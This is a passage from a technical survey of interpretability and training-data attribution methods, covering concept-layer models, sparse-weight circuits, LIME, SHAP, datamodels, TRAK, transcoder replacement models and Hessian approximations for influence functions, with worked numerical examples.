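The split is exact by definition, even if the concepts are badly chosen, because the remainder absorbs any error. Its usefulness depends on how large the remainder is and whether the concepts are named correctly. Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts account for 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes unnamed concepts, which explain little until someone works out what they mean. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100 percent, but the researchers kept it because removing it in a trial reduced the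 model's abilities too much.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, scored between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. These differences in training make it hard to tell how much the concept layer lowers performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computation. They concluded that it lowers performance only slightly and that the effect does not grow with scale.

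Users can also strengthen a concept to steer the text. In a test of the model after its main training, steering made the chosen concept more prominent than a written request did, but produced worse text. On a scale from 0 to 2, text quality was 0.97 with steering, 1.59 with a written request and 1.11 with neither. About a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active. Further training that included steering raised the quality of steered text to 1.06.

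In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing concepts could correct medical errors. They gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised the cases that needed urgent action. On the physician-written cases, it caught 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard.

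| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 associated with the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant. Raising the hazard concepts to high values taken from cases the model had handled correctly did little better, with 19 corrected and 24 lost. The baseline answers came from random sampling, so some might have changed without any intervention. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a user can repair a prediction by finding the relevant concept and changing it.

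### Links to the training data

Guide Labs wrote in its February release statement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model could trace any word it generated to its training data. In the August technical report, Madsen and colleagues more carefully describe the link as "similarity not causation" and contrast it with influence functions. The system turns a generated passage into a list of numbers and searches an index for training passages with similar numbers.

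This link is less built-in than the concept layer, because the index comes from a separate, smaller model and a learned mapping converts Steerling's internal state into that model's representation. The search can find a likely source for a user to check, but a passage may be similar without having affected the output. Madsen and colleagues mention a 2026 system, PRISM, that is closer to prototype networks and finds training examples through a learned prototype layer.

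### Sparse weights

A concept layer explains the last step of a language model but leaves the earlier layers opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model's internal computation readable. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

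They then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could perform a simple task. Across 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

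To check each circuit, the researchers fixed all units outside it at their average values, and the model could still do the task. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance. The researchers could also predict an error from one circuit. The model determined how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

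*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

Sparse weights have much greater drawbacks than a concept layer. With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser weights make a model less capable, and Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider such models extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the best ones. Interpreting a single circuit took a researcher about a day, and the tasks had only two possible answers.

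Like every method in this class, sparse training requires a new model. To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues have begun to train a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with added layers that translate between the two, so that people can study the sparse network instead.

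## Explaining a model through a simpler proxy model

Gao and colleagues train a sparse network alongside an ordinary one so that people can study the sparse network instead. All proxy methods make this kind of substitution, but most use a much smaller substitute, such as a handful of weights or a decision tree that fits on one page.

Ribeiro and colleagues argued for proxies when they introduced LIME. Fitting a proxy requires only the original model's outputs, so the same method works for a neural network, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined) or any future model. The proxy can also use simpler inputs than the model does. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers, while its proxy uses only whether a word is present. The proxy's complexity can also be adjusted to suit the reader. A machine-learning practitioner may understand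 a small network of probabilities, while a lay reader may prefer a few weighted words.

In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. It was a support vector machine that compared whole posts with one another, so its formula didn't assign weights to individual words. LIME explained one of its predictions with a proxy that did assign such weights. The words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

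### How LIME fits its linear model

Let $f$ be the original model, $x$ the input whose prediction needs explaining, and $g$ a candidate proxy. LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

The first term adds up the misfit between the proxy and the model over altered copies $z$ of the input. Each copy's misfit is weighted by $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, which shrinks as the copy's distance $D$ from the original grows. The user chooses the width $\sigma$. The second term measures the proxy's complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the proxy uses at most $K$ words and to infinity otherwise.

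To explain the label a model gives a ten-word sentence, LIME randomly chooses how many words to keep, then which ones. It runs the model on the shortened sentence, records the output, and repeats this thousands of times. It then selects the $K$ most useful words and finds their weights by weighted least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models for which they already knew the important words. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any product review, and LIME's explanations recovered over 90 percent of those words on average. This is encouraging, but the models were simple, and the test did not check whether LIME gave the words the right weights.

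They also describe two cases in which LIME fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, because the tone is not in any one patch. And if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### What a linear proxy hides

The function $x_1x_2$ is about the smallest example of the second problem. If each feature is either on (1) or off (0) and all four inputs have equal weight, the best linear fit is $-\tfrac14+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$.

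| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model | Linear proxy | Model minus proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −¼ | +¼ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ | +¼ |

The proxy's output is off by ¼ at every point. Its slope for $x_1$ implies that turning on $x_1$ always adds ½ to the output. In the model, turning on $x_1$ adds 1 if $x_2$ is on and nothing if $x_2$ is off. The proxy's slope is the average of these two effects, so it is incorrect in both cases.

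A reader can't even tell from the slopes what kind of rule the model follows. Suppose a second model outputs 1 if either feature is on, as in the earlier film-review model, where "awful" or "dreadful" was enough. Its best linear fit is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$. The slopes, and therefore the word scores, are the same as for the model that needs both words, and only the intercept differs.

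The scores also depend on how the fit weights the inputs. If the input with both features on counts four times as much as the empty one, and the two with one feature on count twice as much, the slopes rise from ½ to ⅔. As the weight of the empty input shrinks toward zero, they approach 1, the answer occlusion gives. Zhang and colleagues describe a more general framework, which treats eight methods, including LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients, as ways of fitting a simple model to the original. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and the loss they minimise, so on this view proxy and dependence methods are not sharply distinct.

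### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were chosen heuristically. They instead required that the scores and a base value add up to the model's output, that a missing feature score zero, and that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. Only the Shapley values from game theory meet all three requirements.

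A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. For $x_1x_2$ there are two orders. Adding $x_1$ first changes the output by 0, and adding it second changes the output by 1, so its Shapley value is ½.

Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit gives the same values. With $M$ features, of which $k$ are present in a copy, the weight of that copy is

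$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of ¼, and a copy that keeps two gets ⅛. A copy that has lost nearly all its features therefore counts as much as one that has lost almost none, whereas LIME gives it little weight. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the proxy to match the model exactly at those two inputs.

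For $x_1x_2$, this version of the method (kernel SHAP) gives $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ with no intercept. The proxy is now right when both features are on and when both are off. The stricter requirements have moved the error to the other two inputs, which the user isn't examining. The proxy is wrong there by ½, twice as much as before.

SHAP also has to define what the model outputs when a feature is missing. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output given the features that are present. Since this is hard to compute, they often assume that the features are independent. The average can then include impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

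### Imitating the whole model with a tree

A decision tree can reproduce all four outputs of $x_1x_2$ exactly by checking whether $x_1$ is on and, if so, whether $x_2$ is on. Researchers have long used single trees to imitate complete models, and *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) reviews versions for neural networks and random forests. Unlike LIME's proxy, such a tree is a global explanation, so a user who has checked it doesn't need a new explanation for every prediction.

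Each question in a decision tree splits the examples, so after a few questions too few are left to choose the next one well. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, solve this by generating more examples. They estimate the distribution of the training inputs, draw new inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to a given branch, and label them with the original model. Because the original model supplies the labels, they can generate as many examples as they need.

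Fidelity measures how closely the proxy tree agrees with the model, whether or not the model is right. For a forest that detects prostate cancer, the tree scored 0.90 for agreement with the forest, where 1 is perfect. The forest itself scored only 0.75 against the true diagnoses, so a faithful tree has to copy the forest's mistakes too.

The trees varied widely in how closely they matched the models they approximated. On data about student grades, the mean squared difference between a forest's predictions and its tree's was 0.40. For a neural network the difference was 4.27, not far below the network's own squared error of 6.60, so a user would learn much less about the network from its tree.

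### Datamodels: a proxy for training

LIME, SHAP and extracted trees approximate a trained model, but a proxy can also approximate the training process, taking the list of training points as input and giving the resulting prediction as output. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) build such a proxy by training many networks on random subsets of the data, recording each network's output on one test image, and fitting a linear function with one weight per training point. A penalty on the weights sets many of them to zero.

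For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, an exact linear proxy exists. The mean of any three of these numbers is their sum divided by 3, so each number that is present contributes a third of its value. Because every subset has three members, one can also write the proxy as

$$4+\sum_{i\text{ in the subset}}\frac{x_i-4}{3},$$

which gives 1, 2, 3 and 10 the weights −1, −⅔, −⅓ and 2. In this form the proxy is right for the full set as well, because the weights add up to zero and leave the mean of 4. Taking out 10 subtracts 2, exactly what retraining does, whereas the influence function predicted −1.5. The proxy gets this right because it fits the retrained means, which already include the change in curvature that the influence function ignores.

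The proxy fails outside the subsets it was built for. For the subset containing only 1 and 2, it gives 2.33, but the actual mean is 1.5. Fitting the proxy to pairs instead of triples changes the weight on the value 10 to 3, because each member of a pair has more effect on the mean.

An influence function is a derivative at one trained model, while a datamodel's weight summarises many retrainings that also left out much of the other data. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the training set contains many similar photographs, no single one matters, and large subsets always include enough of them. Small subsets sometimes lack the whole group, so the fit can measure the group's effect and divide it among its members. For an unusual image that depends on two or three training examples, large subsets work better.

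In the main experiment, the researchers trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. Training each network took 17 seconds on one processor. They used the same networks for all 10,000 test images. They used the margin as the output, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained 100 networks on each of several new random subsets and averaged the margins. The correlation between the datamodels' predictions and these averages was above 0.99. More surprisingly, the datamodels also worked for subsets that were far from random. When they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images chosen for their apparent importance to a test image, the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.98. On a set of satellite images it was 0.94. They admit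 that they have very little justification for expecting a linear function to capture the training of a deep network.

Datamodels also showed how few training images some predictions depend on. For a fifth of 300 test images, removing fewer than 40 training images chosen using datamodels was enough to make newly trained networks misclassify the test image on average. The best of the other methods tested had to remove over 600 training images to reach the same share.

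LIME removes pixels from a photograph, so it tests the model on images that aren't ordinary photographs. Datamodels avoid this problem because removing a photograph from a training set leaves an ordinary training set. Apart from the computation they require, their drawback is that they only explain how networks behave on average. Two networks trained on the same images from different random starting points can disagree about a test image, and a datamodel can't explain why one of them got it wrong.

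### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, aimed for similar predictions from a handful of trained networks. Their method has five steps.

1. Approximate the network's output by a linear function of its parameters, close to their trained values. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the output.
2. Shorten each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This approximately preserves the products between gradients, which are all that the next step needs.
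3. Apply a known formula for the effect of leaving one point out of a logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero and move the others toward zero, because most training points hardly affect a given prediction.

In the third step, the score of training point $i$ for a test example $z$ is

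$$\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

Here $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients, $\Phi$ stacks those of all the training points, and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of point $i$. The formula looks much like the influence formula for logistic regression, and Park and colleagues point out that one can derive it as an influence function with a standard approximation to the Hessian. They dropped the correction for leverage because it made little difference in their tests.

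Zhang and colleagues group TRAK with LIME and datamodels as a linear approximation, but it is a hybrid. It linearises the network with a derivative, as an influence function does, and averages over several training runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in any one run.

To compare methods, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of the data. For each half, they added up the scores of the training points in it. They then checked how well the ranking of these sums matched the ranking of the networks' actual outputs. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK could match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time.

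### A proxy for the influence scores

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) uses a proxy to imitate the attribution method itself. Gradient-based scores for a language model are slow to compute because they require a gradient for every training text. Influcoder trains a small encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that the cosine similarity between two texts' lists matches the similarity between their gradients in the large model. Once the encoder is trained, scoring texts no longer requires the large model's gradients.

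Influcoder, an encoder with 68 million parameters, scored training examples for a model with 4 billion parameters 35 times as fast as an efficient gradient method. In one test, each method had to rank 66 toxic chat samples ahead of the rest in a set of 10,000. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order would get less than 0.01, Influcoder scored 0.646 and the best gradient method 0.659. The same kind of encoder without training on gradients scored 0.544, so that training added something beyond similarity of meaning. Influcoder took about 6 minutes, including set-up, and the gradient method took 80.

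Influcoder imitates a simplified influence score. Kachler and colleagues left out the inverse Hessian because estimating it can be unstable, so the encoder does not learn how training points interact. Its performance also drops significantly on kinds of text it was not trained on. A related system, AirRep, learns from the measured results of thousands of small training runs, which makes it closer to a datamodel. Both encoders save time, but they are no easier to interpret than other neural networks, and the explanation they provide is still a list of training texts.

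### Unstable and misleading proxies

LIME's explanation depends on which altered copies it draws, and for $x_1x_2$ the effect is drastic. Any three of the four on/off inputs determine a linear function exactly, so leaving one out gives these slopes:

| Input left out | Slope for $x_1$ | Slope for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_1$ on | 1 | 0 |
| Only $x_2$ on | 0 | 1 |
| Both on | 0 | 0 |

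Each of these four proxies fits its sample perfectly, so the quality of the fit doesn't reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating a proxy's faithfulness on the sample and showing the estimate to the user, but here it would indicate perfect faithfulness for all four. Testing the proxies on fresh samples would reveal the problem.

The usual response is to draw more samples. Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that weighting the copies by distance makes LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. If there are few enough features to run the model on every combination of them, SHAP gives the same scores each time.

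To measure how much more consistent extracted trees become with more samples, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest, which predicts the risk of diabetes, and compared them node by node. With 2,000 samples, 52 percent of the corresponding nodes were identical, and with 20,000 samples, 67 percent were. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because different trees can compute the same function. For example, a tree that computes $x_1x_2$ exactly can split first on either feature. But a reader who assumes that the first feature is the most important would draw opposite conclusions from the two trees.

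A dishonest owner could also build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods query the model with artificial inputs, such as sentences with half their words missing, and these are often easy to tell apart from real ones. A lender's model could detect the artificial inputs and apply a harmless rule to them, while using race to decide on real applicants. The proxy would then describe the harmless rule, even though every output it imitates came from the lender's model.

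Using more realistic inputs makes this deception harder, and Bastani and colleagues get such inputs by sampling from an estimate of the training distribution. An auditor can also compare the proxy's predictions with the model's decisions on real applicants. A developer debugging a model that wasn't built to deceive may still get a misleading answer if the model happens to behave oddly on unrealistic inputs.

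In *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* (2019), Lin, Shafiee and colleagues tested how much an image network relies on the regions that an explanation method marks as important. They removed those regions from 410 photographs that the network had classified correctly. The network changed its answer or lost at least half its confidence for about 38 percent of the photographs with LIME's regions, 44 percent with SHAP's, and 51 percent with those from Expected Gradients, which uses the network's gradients. This is a poor result for the two proxy methods, LIME and SHAP, but the test, like comprehensiveness, can miss important regions when they duplicate each other's evidence.

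### Replacement models for language models

Since 2025, researchers have used a proxy that copies a language model layer by layer to try to trace the steps inside the model, which a list of word weights does not show. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this method at Anthropic and described it in *Circuit Tracing*.

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between word positions, and MLPs, which process each position separately. Single neurons in the MLPs tend to respond to many unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, made of units called features. Each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared difference between the real and reconstructed outputs plus a penalty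 on the features' activity, which correspond to the misfit and complexity terms in LIME.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at each position, and people can often say what those features respond to.

In one example, the prompt introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and then opens a bracket with the letter N, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the replacement model, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right places, which in turn promote "DAG". The replacement model reuses the original model's attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that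 several groups have since re-implemented the method, including for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

How closely a replacement model matches its original depends on the measure. For a single layer, one can divide the size of the reconstruction error by the size of the true output, or calculate the share of the output's variation that the reconstruction explains. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses both measures for a chess-playing network. In every layer, the error was less than 0.3 times the size of the output, and the reconstruction explained more than 0.6 of the variation. These per-layer figures can overstate how well the whole replacement model performs, because errors in early layers feed into later ones.

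A stricter measure is how often the complete replacement model predicts the same next word as the original. Ameisen and colleagues' best transcoder for a small 18-layer model did so 50 percent of the time. They tested it on hard prompts, leaving out every case in which the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives about the same figure for full replacement. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used different transcoders and prompts, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the method has improved. That study also measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are (the KL divergence), since these can differ even when the top word is the same.

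Because only half of the replacement model's words match the original's, a circuit in it might have little to do with the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model to study one prompt. They record the error at each layer for that prompt, add it back as a fixed correction, and freeze the attention patterns. The outputs then match the original model's exactly.

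The match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the steps are right. The linear proxy for $x_1x_2$ could be corrected in the same way. It gives ¾ when both features are on, and adding a fixed correction of ¼ makes it exact at that input. Its slopes stay at ½, so it still predicts that turning off one feature would lower the output by ½, but the output would actually fall from 1 to 0.

To check the steps in a graph, the researchers change a feature's direction in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They found that the responses generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

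*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week research project, found that a cross-layer transcoder can match a network's behaviour while leaving out its intermediate steps. The project used a toy network that computes logical functions in a known way. Where the network reached its answer through a chain of several steps, the transcoder could represent it as a sum of one-step shortcuts from input to output. The common penalties on activity can encourage this, because a chain needs active features at every step and a shortcut doesn't. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

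## What each method needs: differentiability, access and computation

Anthropic's researchers had to record Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity to train a transcoder for it, whereas LIME needs only a model's outputs. Such requirements often determine which explanations a person can get, even if another would be more faithful.

| Approach | Differentiability | Parameters | Training data | Control over training | Model runs or retrainings |
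|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Loss with second derivatives | Yes | Yes | No | No retraining; one gradient per training point |
| Closed-form | Depends on the formula | Usually; OpenAPI needs only probabilities | Only to credit training points | Sometimes, to rebuild or retrain last layers | Often one run; over 8,000 for OpenAPI |
| Dependence | For gradient methods, not for occlusion | For gradient methods, not for occlusion | No | No | From one gradient to hundreds of runs |
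| Composition | Usually, but not for rule lists | Only the built-in component | Yes, often with concept labels | Yes | One new training run, then almost nothing extra |
| Proxy | Not for LIME or SHAP | Not for LIME or SHAP | For datamodels | For datamodels | Thousands of runs, or thousands of retrainings for datamodels |

### Developers, auditors and outside users

A developer who has the training data and can retrain the model can use every method in the table, limited only by computation. Training the networks for Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels would take about 59 days on one processor. For a large language model, even a handful of training runs is too many. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, set aside methods that require repeated training because the main training of a language model takes a lot of computation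 even once.

An auditor with white-box access can compute gradients, find the exact coefficients of a ReLU network and trace circuits. Influence functions also require the training data, which companies often withhold even when they publish a model's parameters. Without it, the auditor can still compute a score for any text that might have been in the training set, but must assume that it was and use substitute data to compute the Hessian.

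Some newer attribution methods follow a training point's effect through the training run, which requires copies of the model saved along the way (checkpoints). In *Bergson*, which describes an open-source library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out that only the final checkpoint is available for models such as Llama and Qwen. Outsiders can therefore use these methods only on further training that they do themselves (fine-tuning).

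A user with only an API can run occlusion, LIME and SHAP, and also OpenAPI if the service returns precise probabilities. In *OpenXAI*, a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) describe a trade-off in which LIME and SHAP work without gradients but query the model repeatedly, while gradient methods need gradients but not repeated queries. Integrated gradients is a partial exception, since it repeats its gradient calculation many times. Access matters more to the user than the number of queries, because thousands of queries may be feasible but no number of them gives the gradient of a loss with respect to hidden parameters.

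### Losses with a kink

Some common losses lack the second derivatives that the influence formula uses. A linear support vector machine gives each training point a score $s$, which is positive if the point is on the correct side of the boundary, and applies the hinge loss $\max(0,1-s)$. This loss falls linearly until $s$ reaches 1 and is zero from there on. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at $s=1$, where it does not exist.

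Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They set the derivatives at the kink in its hinge loss to zero and applied the influence formula to a misclassified test image. They then retrained the model without each of the 100 most influential training points and found that the formula had greatly overestimated the changes. A support vector machine depends on the points at or near the kink, but the second derivative contains no information about how near they are.

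A model with one parameter $\theta$ shows how large the error can be. Suppose that there are three identical training points, each with the score $s=\theta$, and a penalty of $\tfrac12\theta^2$. The total to minimise is

$$3\max(0,1-\theta)+\tfrac12\theta^2,$$

which is lowest at the kink, $\theta=1$. Removing one point changes nothing, because the other two are enough to hold $\theta$ at 1. Now suppose that training stops just short of the kink, at 0.9999. There each point's loss has a slope of −1, and the only curvature is the penalty's, which is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing a point will lower $\theta$ by 1, almost to zero.

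Koh and Liang's remedy was to keep the trained model but calculate its influences with a smooth substitute for the hinge:

$$t\log\!\left(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\right).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this function approaches the hinge loss. Its curvature at $s=1$ is $1/(4t)$, or 250 when $t=0.001$. In the three-point example, the total curvature rises from 1 to about 750, and the predicted change in $\theta$ shrinks to less than 0.001. In the experiment, the predictions with $t=0.001$ had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the original hinge loss. With $t=0.1$ the correlation was 0.91, so $t$ did not have to be chosen exactly.

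ReLU, the nonlinear step in many image networks, has the same kind of kink. Koh and Liang suggest handling it the same way, by training with ReLU and substituting a smooth function to calculate influence. However, they compared their predictions with retraining on an image network that used tanh, which is already smooth, so the comparison didn't test this substitution for ReLU.

In practice, a hidden unit almost never sits exactly on its kink, and software assigns a slope there anyway, so the calculation still runs. But the result can be wrong, because the derivatives describe the network with its current pattern of on and off units, and removing a training point may change that pattern.

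### Boosted decision trees

The questions in a decision tree, such as "is income above 30,000?", change in jumps as the training data change. Gradient boosting adds together many small trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. These models often outperform neural networks on tables of data, so an attribution method that excludes them can't be used on many of the models in industry.

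Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, separated the choice of a tree's questions from that of the numbers in its leaves, the end points that hold its outputs. If the questions stay fixed, the leaf numbers vary smoothly with the weights of the training points. Their method LeafRefit keeps the questions and recalculates every leaf number without a chosen training point. LeafInfluence instead takes the derivative of each leaf number with respect to that point's weight.

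Suppose a leaf in the first tree contains the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 and outputs their mean, 4. Without the 10, LeafRefit gives 2, while LeafInfluence predicts 2.5, the same as the influence function for the plain mean. The change then affects the later trees, because each tree corrects the errors left by the ones before it.

If a training point's weight changes by a small enough amount, the questions in the trees stay the same, so the derivative is sound. Removing the point entirely is a bigger change. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found that removing one or very few training points often altered the structure of the trees.

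Sharchilev and colleagues reported that their algorithms ran much faster than retraining. Brophy and colleagues were later surprised to find that one of these algorithms, LeafInfluence, was slower than retraining from scratch. They could run it only on the 13 smaller of their 22 datasets.

Their alternative, BoostIn, ignores how effects spread from tree to tree. It adapts TracIn, a method for neural networks that multiplies the gradients of a training point and a test point at several checkpoints and adds up the products. BoostIn treats each tree as a training step and counts only the trees in which the two points fall into the same leaf. It was more than 10,000 times as fast as LeafInfluence, and its estimates were at least as good. A second method, TREX, adapts representer points. It measures how similar two inputs are by the leaves they share, giving more weight to leaves with few training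 points, and uses these similarities to fit a model that imitates the trees.

### The cost of the Hessian

For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries. Each of the $n$ training points contributes to every entry, so forming the matrix takes on the order of $np^2$ operations. Inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, because the standard procedure clears $p$ columns one at a time and may have to update all $p^2$ entries each time.

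Koh and Liang's digit classifier had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, so forming and inverting its Hessian takes about 4 trillion operations, which a modern computer can do easily. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would fill about 128 million terabytes at two bytes per entry. A supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second would need about 16,000 years to invert it.

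The influence formula uses $H^{-1}$ only in the product $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient of the test loss, and there are ways to compute this product without writing down $H$.

**Hessian-vector products.** The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. In the report's first example, the gradient was $(6w_1-5,\;2w_2-1)$ and the Hessian had 6 and 2 on its diagonal. The gradient is zero at the minimum, and adding 0.1 to both parameters there changes it to (0.6, 0.2). Dividing by 0.1 gives (6, 2), which is $Hv$ for $v=(1,1)$. For neural networks, an algorithm from 1994 computes these products exactly, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

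**Conjugate gradients.** The vector $H^{-1}v$ is also the value of $t$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12t^\top Ht-v^\top t,$$

because the gradient of this expression, $Ht-v$, is zero exactly when $t=H^{-1}v$. The method of conjugate gradients walks down to the minimum, choosing each new direction so that it does not undo the progress made in earlier ones. For the Hessian above and $v=(1,1)$, it starts at (0, 0), moves to (0.25, 0.25), and then reaches the exact answer, (1/6, 1/2). With $p$ parameters, it may take $p$ steps to get an exact answer, but far fewer usually give a good one. Each step goes through all the training data, which is slow for large datasets.

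**The stochastic recursion.** Koh and Liang found a different method, published in 2016, significantly faster. It starts with $s_0=v$ and repeats

$$s_j=v+(I-H_j)\,s_{j-1},$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of one randomly chosen training point and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the curvature is 0.5 everywhere and $v=1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps ten times and averaged the results, so they sampled fewer points than the training set contained. A single run gave noisier scores but still identified the most influential points.

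The recursion can fail when the curvature is too large or too small. At a curvature of 2.5, the values swing ever further from the answer, so the user first has to scale down the loss. At a curvature of 0.01, the estimate takes about 460 steps to come within 1 percent of the answer. Adding 0.01 to that curvature as damping speeds up the recursion but halves the result, from 100 to 50. A single training point can have the most influence in these low-curvature directions, where the training data only weakly constrain the parameters.

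Once $H^{-1}v$ is known, computing each training point's influence takes one gradient and one dot product. This is trivial for a dataset of digits, but for a language model it requires going through the whole training text again.

### Kronecker factors

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes the approximations that make the Hessian manageable for language models. The first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which combines the network's first derivatives with the curvature of the loss at the output. Unlike the true Hessian, this matrix can't have negative curvature, so a little damping always makes it invertible. It also needs no second derivatives of the network itself, which avoids some of the trouble with ReLU.

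The next approximation treats each layer separately, as if changing the weights in one layer had no effect on the curvature in another. Even one layer's block of the matrix is too large, though. One layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, takes 768 inputs and gives 3,072 outputs. It has about 2.4 million weights, so its block has 5.6 trillion entries.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) shrinks the block by using the structure of a layer's gradient. At each word position, the gradient of a weight is the layer's input $a$ times the slope $s$ of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If $a$ and $s$ are independent of each other, the curvature splits into two small matrices: $A$, the average of $aa^\top$, and $S$, the average of $ss^\top$. For a gradient matrix $G$, the product with the inverse is then simply

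$$A^{-1}G\,S^{-1},$$

leaving out damping. For the GPT-2 layer, the two matrices have about 10 million entries between them. Inverting both takes on the order of 30 billion operations instead of $10^{19}$.

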